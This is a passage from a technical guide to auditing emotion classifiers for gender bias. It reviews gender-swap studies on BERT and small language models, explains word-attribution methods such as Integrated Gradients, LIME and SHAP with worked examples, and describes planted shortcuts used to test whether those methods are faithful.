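Bhardwaj, Majumder and Poria (2020), in *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT*, trained small networks on the same competition's tweets, using BERT's representation of each tweet as the input. They left BERT unchanged so that any gap would mostly reflect what it had already learned. With representations from BERT's final layer, the scores matched the stereotype of angry men and sad women. The anger score was higher for the male version in 366 of 385 pairs, and the sadness score was higher for the female version in 339.

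When Bhardwaj and colleagues used the second-to-last layer instead of the final one, the gender differences in predicted anger and sadness kept the same direction, but the difference in joy reversed. Predicted joy was higher for men in 291 pairs with the final layer and higher for women in 310 pairs with the second-to-last layer. The paper reports p-values only as upper limits, 0.05 for anger and 0.20 for the other emotions in the final layer, so the counts are more informative than the tests.

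Câmara, Taneja and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping the Multilingual Margins*, extended the corpus with new sets of names and translated it into Spanish and Arabic. They replaced the t-test with Beta regression, a method for scores between 0 and 1, and fitted

score = β₀ + β₁ · minority + β₂ · woman + β₃ · (minority × woman).

The coefficient β₂ measures the difference between women and men outside the minority group, and β₃ measures any further difference for minority women. With the original names, the English BERT model had a β₂ of −0.021 for anger, +0.026 for fear and +0.017 for sadness, again in the direction of the stereotype. All three were statistically significant but tiny. If the coefficients are in log-odds, as is usual for beta regression, −0.021 lowers a score of 0.50 to about 0.495.

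The choice of names could reverse the result. A multilingual version of BERT had an anger β₂ of +0.018 with the original English names, but −0.014 and −0.012 with the two new English sets. All three values were significant at the 1% level. In Arabic, all five models scored anger lower for women. Arabic verbs and many Spanish adjectives change form with the person's gender, so a swap in those languages can alter several words, and the gap may partly reflect how common each form is in the training text. Câmara and colleagues describe the results as contradictory across languages, emotions and models. Some models were also poor at the task. The multilingual BERT's fear scores for Arabic tweets had a correlation of only 0.11 with the correct scores.

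Their support vector machine showed no significant gender effect in English, although it was trained on tweets from the same competition as Kiritchenko and Mohammad's baseline. The two results may not conflict, because their regression, as described, does not pair each sentence with its gender-swapped counterpart. Differences between, say, "furious" and "annoyed" therefore remain as unexplained variation, which can hide a small gender gap.

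These models predict intensity. In *Understanding latent affective bias in large pre-trained neural language models*, Kadan, Deepak P. and colleagues (2024) instead fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2, XLNet and T5 to choose between anger, fear, joy and sadness, and they report statistically significant bias. In one of their examples, the prediction was joy for "Men know how to drive" and fear for "Women know how to drive". In another, the joy score was 0.700 for "He eventually wants to become a doctor" and 0.506 for the same sentence with "she". They chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how often labels change. They left out the corpus's sentences without emotion words, but they also used pairs written by crowdworkers. Those pairs are more varied than templates but come without correct emotion labels.

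Runs on newer models are scarce. Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025), in *No LLM is Free From Bias*, asked four small language models to rate the intensity of the emotion in each sentence from 1 to 100. The table gives the average score for women minus the average for men:

| Model | Anger | Fear | Joy | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaMA-1.1B | −3.48 | −0.80 | +0.42 | −0.17 |
| Phi-3.5B | +0.06 | +0.53 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
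| Mistral-7B | +1.23 | +1.55 | +1.21 | +0.53 |
| LLaMA-8B | +1.95 | +3.33 | +0.88 | +1.75 |

Kumar and colleagues say that all the models score women slightly higher, but TinyLLaMA did so only for joy. The largest gap in that direction was 3.33 points, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is similar to the averages from 2018. Some of the differences may be random, because the models sampled their answers and the same sentence could get a different score on a second run. Kumar and colleagues report no significance test for these gaps. TinyLLaMA's average for sentences with "displeasing" was 67 for men and 43 for women, and no other model had a gap nearly as large. With a model that samples, the auditor should score each sentence several times and check how much the answers vary when the gender words stay the same.

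No one seems to have published results for the leading models of 2026 on the corpus. Anyone who wants to test them can use Algorithmic Bias Lab's *The Expanded Equity Corpus*, which provides code for adding gender-neutral pronouns and new groups of names.

### Why assigning a persona is a different test

Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found much larger gaps when they told five language models to answer as a man or as a woman. They used 7,586 events from ISEAR and three wordings of the instruction, which produced 227,580 answers. After they removed answers of more than one word, 212,936 remained. The most common emotions included these:

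| Emotion | Answering as a man | Answering as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Frustration | 9,419 | 5,990 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 |

The models often predicted the same emotion for an event whether the persona was a man or a woman. When they predicted anger for the man, they also predicted it for the woman 53% of the time. Otherwise, they mostly predicted emotions such as sadness, fear and hurt for the woman. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) reports a similar pattern for personas with a nationality. Adding a gender increased anger and disgust for men, and sadness and fear for women.

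These gaps do not carry over directly to an emotion classifier, because the gender came from the instruction, not the text. A classifier uses the words of a text to predict which emotion it expresses. A model given a persona must instead predict what a person would feel, with almost no information about that person except their gender. One of the instructions also told the models to answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity", which encourages generalisations about men or women.

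The persona also describes the person who has the feeling and reports the event, so it is closer to the writer's gender than to the subject's gender, which a pronoun swap changes.

Studies may disagree about anger partly because their models give answers in different forms. A model that must name one emotion will name anger less often if it names sadness more often. The 2018 systems scored each emotion separately, so a system that treated women as more emotional in general could raise both scores. Most sentences in the corpus also name the emotion, so a stereotype has less influence on the prediction. But these differences can't fully explain the disagreement, because Bhardwaj and colleagues used intensity scores on the same corpus and found more anger for men. The pretrained model and the other resources probably matter as well. An auditor should not assume a direction in advance, so a two-sided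 test, which looks for a gap either way, is safer.

### Cues and contexts that a swap test misses

A swap test covers only the words on the auditor's list. A classifier may give the same output for "she" and "he" and still react to "bride", "beard" or some proxy cue. Leaving these other cues in place can also distort the test. If "She fixed her make-up and left" becomes "He fixed his make-up and left", the model may react to the unusual combination rather than to the pronoun alone.

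Templates control the wording so tightly that they produce sentences few people would send to a support desk, such as "The situation makes her feel vexed". *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the Equity Evaluation Corpus as a "stress test rather than a demographic mirror". A gap in predictions on the corpus shows that gender words can change the model's output, but the gap may be much larger or smaller in ordinary text.

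Changing one other word in a sentence can change how much a gender swap moves the prediction. *Double Perturbation* (2021) gives an example from sentiment classification, using a film review that mentions "our boy". Changing "boy" to "girl" raised the probability of a positive label from 55% to 67%. When "mason-dixon line" was replaced with "phone line", the same swap raised it from 44% to 58%, which changed the predicted label. In another variant, the two probabilities differed by only six points. An auditor who tests a single version of each sentence could easily miss such a label change.

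First names also suggest race, age and social class, so swapping them can change more than gender. Replacing "Latoya" with "Alan", for example, changes the likely race too. Matching names by race helps, but names of the same race may still suggest different generations. *EQUITRIAGE* separates these effects with two extra comparisons. One keeps the name and changes the stated gender, so that "Keisha, 59-year-old female" becomes "Keisha, 59-year-old male". The other replaces "Keisha" with a name of the same gender and race, such as "Aaliyah".

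The second comparison measures how much the output moves when the gender stays the same. *Counter-GAP* (2023) makes this comparison for coreference, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. A BERT model gave inconsistent answers in 20.8% of cases when the swap crossed genders and in 16.0% when the names changed but the gender did not, so only the difference of 4.8 percentage points counts as gender bias. For an emotion classifier, the auditor can measure the mean absolute gap in predictions between pairs of female names and between pairs of male names, then subtract the average of those two gaps from the gap between female and male names.

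## Computing and reading word-level attributions

An attribution map scores every word in a text, so unlike a swap test, it can point to a cue missing from the auditor's list. Several methods compute these maps, and they can give different scores for the same model and sentence. In the formulas below, x is the text and F is the output the auditor wants to explain, such as the score for sadness.

### Leave-one-out

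The simplest method deletes one word, runs the model again and records the change:

score(i) = F(x) − F(x without word i).

A positive score means the word raised the output. The toy classifier described earlier adds word weights to get its logit, which it then converts into a probability. Deleting "she" from "She was upset" lowers the logit from 0.89 to 0.20, so "she" scores 0.69, which is its weight.

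A text of 20 words needs 21 runs, one for the full text and one for each deletion. Deletion also leaves fragments such as "was upset", and the broken grammar may itself affect a neural model's output. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, call the method occlusion and replace the word with a blank instead of deleting it.

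### Gradient times input

A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, its embedding. The gradient of F with respect to one of these numbers is the rate at which F changes as that number increases. Gradient times input multiplies each number by its gradient and adds up the products:

score(i) = Σₖ eᵢₖ × ∂F/∂eᵢₖ.

Here eᵢₖ is the k-th number in the embedding of word i. The method takes very little compute, because one forward pass and one backward pass through the network give the scores for all the words. But a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes to the text. If several words point to sadness and the output has levelled off near its maximum, every gradient can be close to zero, even though removing those words together would change the prediction.

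Adding up the products keeps the sign of the score. Many researchers instead take the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares, which makes every score positive. Atanasova and colleagues compared the L2 norm with a plain average, which also keeps the sign. For a transformer that classified the sentiment of tweets, gradient times input scored 0.75 on a combination of five quality measures with the L2 norm and 0.31 with the average. They suspect that averaging so many numbers smooths out the differences between words. An auditor needs the sign to tell whether "she" raises or lowers the sadness score, so this result is a reason to get signed scores from another method.

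### Integrated Gradients and the reference input

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method compares the text with a reference input x′, usually an empty or neutral text, and adds up the gradients along a straight line from the reference to the text:

score(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

At α = 0 the input is the reference, and at α = 1 it is the full text. For a neural model, the auditor applies the formula to each number in a word's embedding and adds up the results. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at points along the line, so using 50 points takes about 50 times as much computation as gradient times input.

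The exact scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property known as completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that the size and sign of a score are meaningful because each score is part of a known total. If the computed scores don't add up to this total, the approximation needs more points.

The toy classifier's logit is a plain sum, so its gradients are constant and each word's score is its weight times the change in its presence. The table gives the scores for "She was upset" with three reference inputs, and "was" scores zero with all three.

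| Reference input | Logit of reference | Score of "she" | Score of "upset" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty text | 0 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| "He was upset" | −0.49 | 1.39 | 0 |
| The same sentence with a pronoun of weight zero | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0 |

"She" accounts for 0.69 of the total of 0.89, or 78%, when the reference input is the empty text. When the reference is "He was upset", the same word gets about 1.39 and "upset" gets nothing, because both sentences contain it. Both maps are correct, but the choice of reference changes what they measure. The first divides up the effect of the whole sentence, while the second shows which words make the output differ from the one for a man.

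When the text and the reference differ in only one word, completeness assigns that word the whole difference in the model's output, as Sundararajan and colleagues note. The score of 1.39 is therefore the swap gap in logits, and the map adds nothing to a swap test here. A gender-swapped reference is more useful for a sentence with several gender cues, such as "She lost her mother's ring", because the map divides the gap among them. To compare "she" with "upset", the auditor needs the empty reference.

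For text models, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an embedding of zeros as the empty reference. No word has that embedding, and the points along the line don't correspond to words, so the network processes inputs unlike any in its training data. Its output for the reference may also favour a common label, and no word gets credit for that part of the prediction.

Averaging the scores over several references makes the map depend less on any one of them. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the averaged scores add up to F(x) minus the average output of the references. In the toy example, using "She was upset" and "He was upset" equally often as references gives an average reference logit of 0.20 and a score of 0.69 for "she".

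Several proofs single out Integrated Gradients as the only method with certain desirable properties. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof fixes the type of method and the path in advance, so the auditor still has to justify these choices. The proofs also don't determine which reference to use.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many copies of a text with random words deleted, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. The coefficient of each word in the linear model is its score. In the notation of Gupta, Vijay and Ramesh, in *Beyond the Binary*, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

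L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

Here f is the classifier, and L measures how badly g matches f's outputs. πₓ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original text, and Ω penalises a complicated g, such as one that uses many words.

LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on a commercial model whose internals are secret. It deletes words at random, so a second run can give different scores for the same text. Gupta and colleagues add that LIME's settings can also change the scores. An auditor should repeat the calculation with several random seeds and report how much each gender cue's score varies.

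### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. Here the players are words and the payoff is the model's output. Imagine adding the words to an empty text one at a time. A word's Shapley value is the change in output when it joins, averaged over every possible order:

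φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [F(S with i) − F(S)].

The sum runs over every set S of words that excludes word i. Here |S| is the number of words in S, and n is the number of words in the text. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. As with Integrated Gradients, the scores add up to the output for the text minus the output for the empty text.

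A text of 20 words has more than a million subsets of words. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that calculating Shapley values exactly is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as texts get longer. SHAP software therefore estimates them. Kernel SHAP, for example, fits a linear model to altered copies of the text, as LIME does, but weights the copies so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. It wrongly assumes that words occur independently of one another, so many of the copies are fragments such as "she the left", and a word's score partly reflects how the classifier handles nonsense.

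Atanasova and colleagues measured the number of arithmetic operations that each method needed. For their transformer, the costs relative to gradient times input were roughly these:

| Method | Tweets | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 12 | 120 |
| LIME | 570 | 750 |
| Shapley values, estimated by sampling | 260 | 4,500 |

The amount of computation depends heavily on the settings. On a third dataset, which contains sentence pairs, LIME needed only about four times as much computation as gradient times input. Computation also limits how many texts an auditor can use. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) computed SHAP scores on all its letters for two small models, but on only 100 letters for the larger Llama model.

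### When words matter only in combination

In the toy example, with the empty text as the reference, all these methods give "she" a score of 0.69, apart from small estimation errors and any penalty that LIME applies. The scores match because the logit is a sum of one weight per word. Neural classifiers also respond to combinations of words, so the methods can give different scores for the same word.

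Suppose a model outputs 1 if a text contains both "she" and "cried", and 0 otherwise. In "She cried", deleting either word lowers the output from 1 to 0, so leave-one-out gives each word a score of 1, and the scores add up to 2. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the words can be added. Only the second word added raises the output, by 1, so each word gets an average of 0.5. Integrated Gradients also gives each word 0.5 if the network computes the output by multiplying two numbers, one for the presence of each word. The gradient for "she" is then the number for "cried", which rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the line and averages 0.5. Without a penalty, LIME's scores fall between 0.5 and 1, depending on how much more weight it gives to copies that resemble the original.

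The opposite case is common with gender cues. In "She slammed her door", the model may need only one of the two pronouns to detect that the sentence is about a woman. If the output is 1 when at least one of them is present, deleting either one alone changes nothing because the other remains.

| Method | Both words needed | Either word enough |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
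| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

An auditor who relied on leave-one-out would conclude that the second model ignores gender. Removing all the gender cues at once would avoid this mistake. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients detect the cues but give each one only half the credit, so the auditor should add up the scores of all the gender cues in a sentence before judging their influence.

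### Attention weights

A transformer such as BERT builds its representation of each word by taking a weighted average over all the words in the text. The attention weights are the weights in this average:

aᵢ = exp(bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(bⱼ),

where bᵢ is a relevance score that the model computes for word i. The model calculates these weights for every prediction anyway, so they cost nothing extra. But they are always positive and add up to 1, so they can't show whether "she" pushed the prediction towards sadness or away from it. The standard version of BERT also has 144 sets of attention weights, and an auditor must decide how to combine them.

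Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jeyaraj and Delany (2024) summarise the debate. Jain and Wallace (2019) concluded that attention is not a robust indicator of a word's importance, and Serrano and Smith (2019) found it a noisy one. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) challenged the claim that attention is not an explanation. One reason for doubt is that a model applies most of its attention to representations that already contain information from neighbouring words. A high weight on "door" may therefore reflect information from "she".

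Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, tested attention as an attribution method on a model for which they knew the correct attribution. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, so that only the articles could predict the label. The model was right more than 97% of the time, yet the articles received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

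In another version, only the articles in the second half of each review carried information about the label. Over 11 training runs, these articles received an average of 12.0% of the attention, and the useless articles in the first half received 12.6%. The model was a small recurrent network, so the figures may not carry over to BERT. But articles, like pronouns, are short and frequent grammatical words, and attention did not distinguish the informative ones even though nothing else could explain the predictions. So low attention on "she" is not evidence that a classifier ignores it.

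Combining attention with another method can make the scores harder to interpret. In their 2024 paper, Jeyaraj and Delany ranked words by the attention score divided by the SHAP value. A word with a SHAP value of 0.01 ranks above one with a value of 0.10 if both get equal attention. So the high rank of "she" in their sentence about a woman who liked to bake is weak evidence that the word contributed much to the prediction.

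### Computing maps for an audit

The auditor first chooses which output to explain. Logits are better than probabilities, because a probability close to 0 or 1 barely changes even when a word has a large weight, as with "She was furious" in the toy example.

In a classifier that can assign several emotions, each emotion has its own logit, and the auditor can explain them separately. A classifier that must choose one emotion converts all the logits into probabilities together, and raising every logit by the same amount changes nothing. A contrast between two emotions is more informative there:

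F = logit(sadness) − logit(anger) = log[P(sadness) / P(anger)].

With Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, a word's contrast score is its score for sadness minus its score for anger. If "she" raises both emotions equally, its contrast score is zero, so the auditor should also compare each emotion with the neutral label if there is one.

Next, the auditor merges the scores of word fragments. Language models split less common words into pieces, and each piece gets its own score. *GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "benchmark", which BERT may split into "bench" and "mark", and adds the two scores together. Adding matters for first names, because rarer names tend to have more pieces, and averaging the pieces would understate their effect. *GECOBench* also rescales the scores in each sentence into positive shares to measure how much of the map falls on gender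 words, but an audit should keep the original signs.

Shares can also mislead when words have scores with opposite signs. In "She was furious", the toy model gives "she" +0.69 and "furious" −3.00, so the total is −2.31 and the pronoun's share of it would be −30%. Reporting the scores themselves is clearer.

The auditor then averages each word's scores over all the texts that contain it. As with swap gaps, the auditor needs both a signed average, which shows the usual direction of the effect, and an average of the absolute values, which shows its usual size.

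Rare words need care because a few unusual texts can give them extreme averages. If a word's scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, the standard error of the average is 0.03 for a word in 300 texts and 0.17 for a word in 12. The study of recommendation letters kept only words that appeared at least 20 times. *Computational Analysis of Gender Depiction in the Comedias of Calderón* (2024), which applied Integrated Gradients to a classifier of characters' gender, notes that many infrequent words occur only in male or only in female speech and can look highly informative. Researchers therefore usually restrict such analyses to the most frequent words or to a middle range of frequency.

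An average score of +0.40 for "she" means little without a comparison. Emotion words such as "crying" show how high real evidence scores in the same model. Neutral words that are about as frequent as the gender cue show how high a word can score without being evidence of emotion. For "she", these might be "it", "that" and "with", but a kinship term needs rarer words, such as "kitchen" or "Tuesday".

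### What a shortcut looks like

Suppose that a classifier gives these scores for "She slammed the door and left" and for the same sentence with "he", using the contrast between sadness and anger and a reference whose output is zero:

| Word | Version with "she" | Version with "he" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | +0.60 | −0.50 | 1.10 |
| slammed | −0.30 | −0.45 | 0.15 |
| door | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
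| left | +0.15 | +0.10 | 0.05 |
| Total | +0.40 | −0.90 | 1.30 |

The first map looks suspicious because the pronoun has the largest score. Without its contribution, the total would be negative and the prediction would be anger.

Because both maps use the same reference, completeness makes the differences in the last column add up to the swap gap of 1.30. Most of the gap comes from the pronoun, but 0.15 comes from "slammed", which counts more toward anger when the subject is a man. In the earlier example of "she" and "cried", half of the gap would appear in the score of "cried". An auditor who looks only at the scores of gender words can therefore underestimate how much gender affects the output.

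A single map can't establish that a shortcut exists, since the pronoun's score may depend on the rest of the sentence. Over many texts, the averages might look like this:

| Word | Signed average | Average absolute score |
|---|---|---|
| she | +0.41 | 0.45 |
| he | −0.38 | 0.43 |
| crying | +1.90 | 1.95 |
| furious | −2.60 | 2.62 |
| it, that, with | +0.01 | 0.12 |

These invented figures would be good reason to suspect a gender shortcut. "She" and "he" have opposite signs, and their absolute scores are almost four times as large as those of the neutral words. "She" has about a fifth of the effect of "crying", which is enough to decide the label when a text has no clear emotion words. If both pronouns had scored about +0.40, the model might instead associate any mention of another person with sadness. The auditor should also check whether "wife", "sister" and female names have the same sign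 as "she". If they don't, the model has learned something about particular words rather than gender in general.

Sorting the whole vocabulary by average score can also reveal proxy cues. The researchers who studied recommendation letters did this with SHAP. They removed the explicit gender words, trained models to predict the applicant's gender from what remained, and looked for the words with the highest and lowest average scores. An auditor of an emotion classifier would pick out the top words for sadness that aren't about feeling, then check whether they occur more often with one gender in the training data.

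Agreement between two attribution methods doesn't show that a word is good evidence for the label. In *Ben-Misandry* (2026), a study of Bengali comments hateful toward men, SHAP and LIME picked out the same top words. The researchers generated the comments with GPT-4.1 and warn that the classifier may be exploiting that model's narrow vocabulary. Both methods could be right about which words the classifier used even if those words are shortcuts.

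Disagreement between maps is harder to resolve. Wilming and colleagues trained several versions of BERT to recognise the grammatical gender of sentences and compared maps of one sentence about a woman. Gradient times input gave a high score to "she" in one version and to the name "Bella" in another, although both versions classified more than 96% of test sentences correctly. Other attribution methods gave different scores again. Wilming and colleagues warn that in tasks such as sentiment analysis, a method may wrongly highlight gender words, and a developer would not know whether the classifier or the map was at fault. A high score for a gender cue in an emotion classifier should therefore prompt a swap test of that cue and the checks in the next section.

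### Comparing four methods with human annotation

In *Detecting Gender Stereotypical Language using Model-agnostic and Model-specific Explanations*, Jeyaraj and Delany (2025) compared LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and attention on a BERT model they had trained to detect gender stereotypes in short statements. They also asked three people to highlight the words that made each statement stereotypical. At least two annotators agreed on some words in 1,328 texts, and all three did in 540. For each method, the researchers chose a threshold and treated words that scored above it as influential.

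They measured agreement by dividing the number of words in both sets by the number in either set:

| Method | Words chosen by at least two annotators | Words chosen by all three |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 32.4% | 23.9% |
| SHAP | 37.6% | 11.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 36.5% | 26.2% |
| Attention | 37.9% | 17.3% |

SHAP, Integrated Gradients and attention picked nearly the same words, with 93% to 96% agreement between each pair. LIME agreed with each of them only 65% to 67% of the time. It picked fewer words per text but found more explicitly gendered words than the other methods, though far fewer than the annotators did. Jeyaraj and Delany suggest that LIME differs because it explains individual predictions, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients are more global. That seems doubtful, since all four methods scored one text at a time. The best combination of methods reached 38.2%, hardly better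 than attention alone.

More than 95% of the words that the methods picked were not explicitly gendered, and pronouns such as "she" rarely appeared. However, the researchers had discarded the attribution scores for stopwords, the very common words that text-processing software often filters out. Standard stopword lists include "he", "she" and "her", so the rarity of pronouns in the results doesn't show that the model ignored them. An audit for gender shortcuts needs to include these words.

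Human annotation is also a poor standard for finding shortcuts. Annotators mark the words they consider evidence, and a shortcut is by definition not evidence. If a classifier relies on "she" to predict sadness, an accurate map will not match the annotation of someone who highlights only "slammed". The study is useful mainly for showing how much the choice of method affects the result. Agreement with annotators was also much lower on the sentiment of film reviews (4% to 12%) than on hate speech (44% to 65%), and sentiment is the closer of the two to emotion.

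### Attribution studies of emotion classifiers

No published study seems to have measured how much gender words contribute to an emotion classifier's output. Odbal and colleagues noted in 2022 that very little work had dealt with gender in emotion detection, and later studies such as Herbert and colleagues' compare the predicted labels without scoring the words. In *Towards Interpretable Emotion Classification*, Fahim Siddiqui, Inkpen and Gelbukh (2024) applied LIME and SHAP to a RoBERTa model that recognises 11 emotions in tweets, but they aimed to explain its decisions in general. *Informative Speech Features based on Emotion Classes and Gender* examines gender in speech, where the inputs are properties of the sound rather than words.

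The closest studies use sentiment models. *Integrating Explainability for Sentiment Interpretation, Misclassification, and Bias Detection* (2026) combines swap tests with SHAP and Integrated Gradients on a model trained on posts about women in science and technology. Both the sentiment scores and the word scores differed systematically by gender in pairs such as "Women in STEM" and "Men in STEM".

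Gupta and colleagues come closer to emotion classification because they used sentences from Kiritchenko and Mohammad's Equity Evaluation Corpus. They kept the seven templates with emotion words and added gender-neutral versions, such as "my parent" alongside "my mother" and "my father". This gave 280 sentences for each combination of emotion and gender. Their model, a version of XLM-RoBERTa trained on tweets, classified sentiment, so the expected label was negative for anger, fear and sadness, and positive for joy.

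The table gives the average SHAP scores for some of the terms. A positive score seems to mean that the word pushed the model towards the expected sentiment.

| Word | Anger | Fear | Joy | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | −0.17 | −0.17 | +0.08 | −0.15 |
| he | −0.06 | −0.05 | +0.10 | −0.06 |
| mother | −0.52 | −0.57 | +0.54 | −0.56 |
| father | +0.17 | +0.11 | −0.21 | +0.10 |
| daughter | +0.01 | −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
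| son | +0.21 | +0.20 | −0.16 | +0.21 |

On this reading, "mother" made every kind of sentence look more positive, while "father" and "son" made them look more negative. In the anger sentences, the nine female terms average −0.13 and the nine male terms +0.03. This fits the 2018 competition, where most systems with a consistent gap in valence scored women higher. But "mother" and "sister" account for much of the difference, and without them the female average is only −0.05. Gupta and colleagues likewise conclude that the bias varies too much between words to count as a general effect of gender.

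The study used LIME to count how often the gendered term contributed more than 10% of the probability of the expected answer. In the sadness sentences, this happened 17 times out of 280 for male terms, 19 for female terms and 49 for neutral terms. The neutral terms mostly pushed the model towards negative sentiment, so "they" would be a poor neutral reference input for this model. The study doesn't report the scores of the emotion words in the same sentences, which makes it hard to judge whether 10% is a large contribution.

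LIME and SHAP often disagreed about the direction of an effect. They gave the same sign to only four of the nine female terms in the anger, fear and sadness sentences, about as many as expected by chance. "Mother" had the largest SHAP scores of any term, but LIME gave it the opposite sign for all four emotions.

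## Checking that an attribution map is right

LIME and SHAP gave "mother" opposite signs in the same kinds of sentence, and nothing in either map shows which one to believe. An auditor needs a faithful map, meaning one whose scores reflect what the model used. If a classifier predicts sadness from "she", a map that highlights only "crying" will convince most readers but still be wrong. There is usually no correct map to compare with, because nobody knows in advance which words a neural classifier uses. Researchers can get around this by training a model to rely on a cue they choose.

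### Planted shortcuts

A planted shortcut is an artificial cue that researchers add to training data so that they know the correct attribution. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) used planted shortcuts to compare attribution methods on film reviews and on Wikipedia comments labeled as toxic or not. The paper opens with an example sentence in which one method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score and two others gave it the lowest, all for the same BERT model.

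To plant the simplest shortcut, they added two new symbols to the model's vocabulary, one for each label. They then copied random texts, inserted one of the symbols at a random position in each copy, and gave the copy that symbol's label regardless of its content. For example, a scathing review with the "positive" symbol was labeled positive. These copies made the training set 20% larger. In two harder versions, a symbol determined the label only if another particular symbol was also present, or the order of two symbols determined it. Real shortcuts can work this way too. A "3" in a film review means little by itself, but "3 out of 10" marks the review as negative.

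Bastings and colleagues then confirmed that the models used the symbols by building a test set in which every text contained the shortcut and the shortcut determined the label. Models trained with the planted copies got at least 99.7% of these texts right, while models trained only on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. On ordinary test texts, the planted shortcuts lowered average accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, so normal testing would hardly have revealed them.

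Each attribution method received two scores, precision and mean rank. Precision is the share of the planted symbols that appear at the top of the ranking. With one symbol, it is the proportion of texts in which that symbol has the highest score. Mean rank is how far down the ranking a reader must go, on average, to find all the symbols. If two symbols come first and ninth in a sentence, the precision is 0.5 and the rank is 9. For one symbol in a 20-word sentence, a random ranking would have a precision of 0.05 on average.

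The table gives precision on short film reviews for BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word. "Gradient length" is the L2 norm of the gradient, not multiplied by the input. Integrated Gradients used a placeholder token as its reference input here.

| Method | BERT: one symbol | BERT: symbol in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one symbol | LSTM: symbol in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
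|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Gradient length was almost perfect on BERT but found only about half the symbols in the LSTM's harder tasks. Gradient times input did well on the LSTM and badly on BERT. Success on the one-symbol shortcut also did not reliably predict success on the harder ones.

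Settings mattered as much as the choice of method. With one symbol in long film reviews, Integrated Gradients on BERT had a precision of 0.99 with the placeholder as reference, 0.59 with an embedding of zeros, and 0.28 with the padding token, which normally fills unused space at the end of a text. Explaining probabilities instead of logits lowered the best precision from 0.99 to 0.80. Using 1,000 points along the line instead of 100 made little difference. LIME usually improved with 1,000 altered copies instead of 100, but gained little from 3,000.

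Gradient length, the best method for BERT, gives scores without a sign. Averaging the gradient keeps the sign, but its precision on BERT was only 0.34 to 0.46. An auditor could use gradient length to find candidate words and then a swap test to find the direction of their effect. Bastings and colleagues trained each model only once, and all their tasks had two labels, so their ranking of methods may not generalize.

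### Planting a gender-like word in an emotion classifier

The same procedure can test attribution methods on an emotion classifier. Suppose the labels are sadness and anger. The auditor invents two pronouns, "dax" and "wug", and adds each to the vocabulary as a single token so that its score isn't split. The auditor then copies texts whose only gender cue is a single "she" or "he" and replaces that pronoun with an invented one. The auditor labels every copy with "dax" as sadness and every copy with "wug" as anger, so "Dax slammed the door and left" becomes a sadness example. Replacing a pronoun keeps the grammar intact and puts the cue where a real gender cue would be.

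The auditor then fine-tunes the same pretrained model twice, once with the copies and once without them. On new texts in which the invented pronoun determines the label, the first model should be right almost every time and the second about half the time. If so, the auditor uses each candidate method to compute maps for the first model and counts how often the invented pronoun has the highest score. If a method fails this easy test, the auditor shouldn't use it to look for "she".

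Real gender cues are weaker. In the invented dataset used earlier, "she" went with sadness two thirds of the time. The auditor can imitate this without changing any labels by putting "dax" into a set of texts that is two-thirds sad, "wug" into a set that is two-thirds angry, and a third pronoun, "fep", into equal numbers of sad and angry texts. Both the pronouns and the emotion words now help predict the label, so the correct score for "dax" is no longer known. But the auditor can replace "dax" with "fep" in the test texts and measure how much the output changes. If the change is clear, a good method should give "dax" a larger absolute score than "fep" on average. If "fep" also scores high although replacing it with another neutral invented word has no effect, the method is producing false alarms.

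### Cues that the auditor does not suspect

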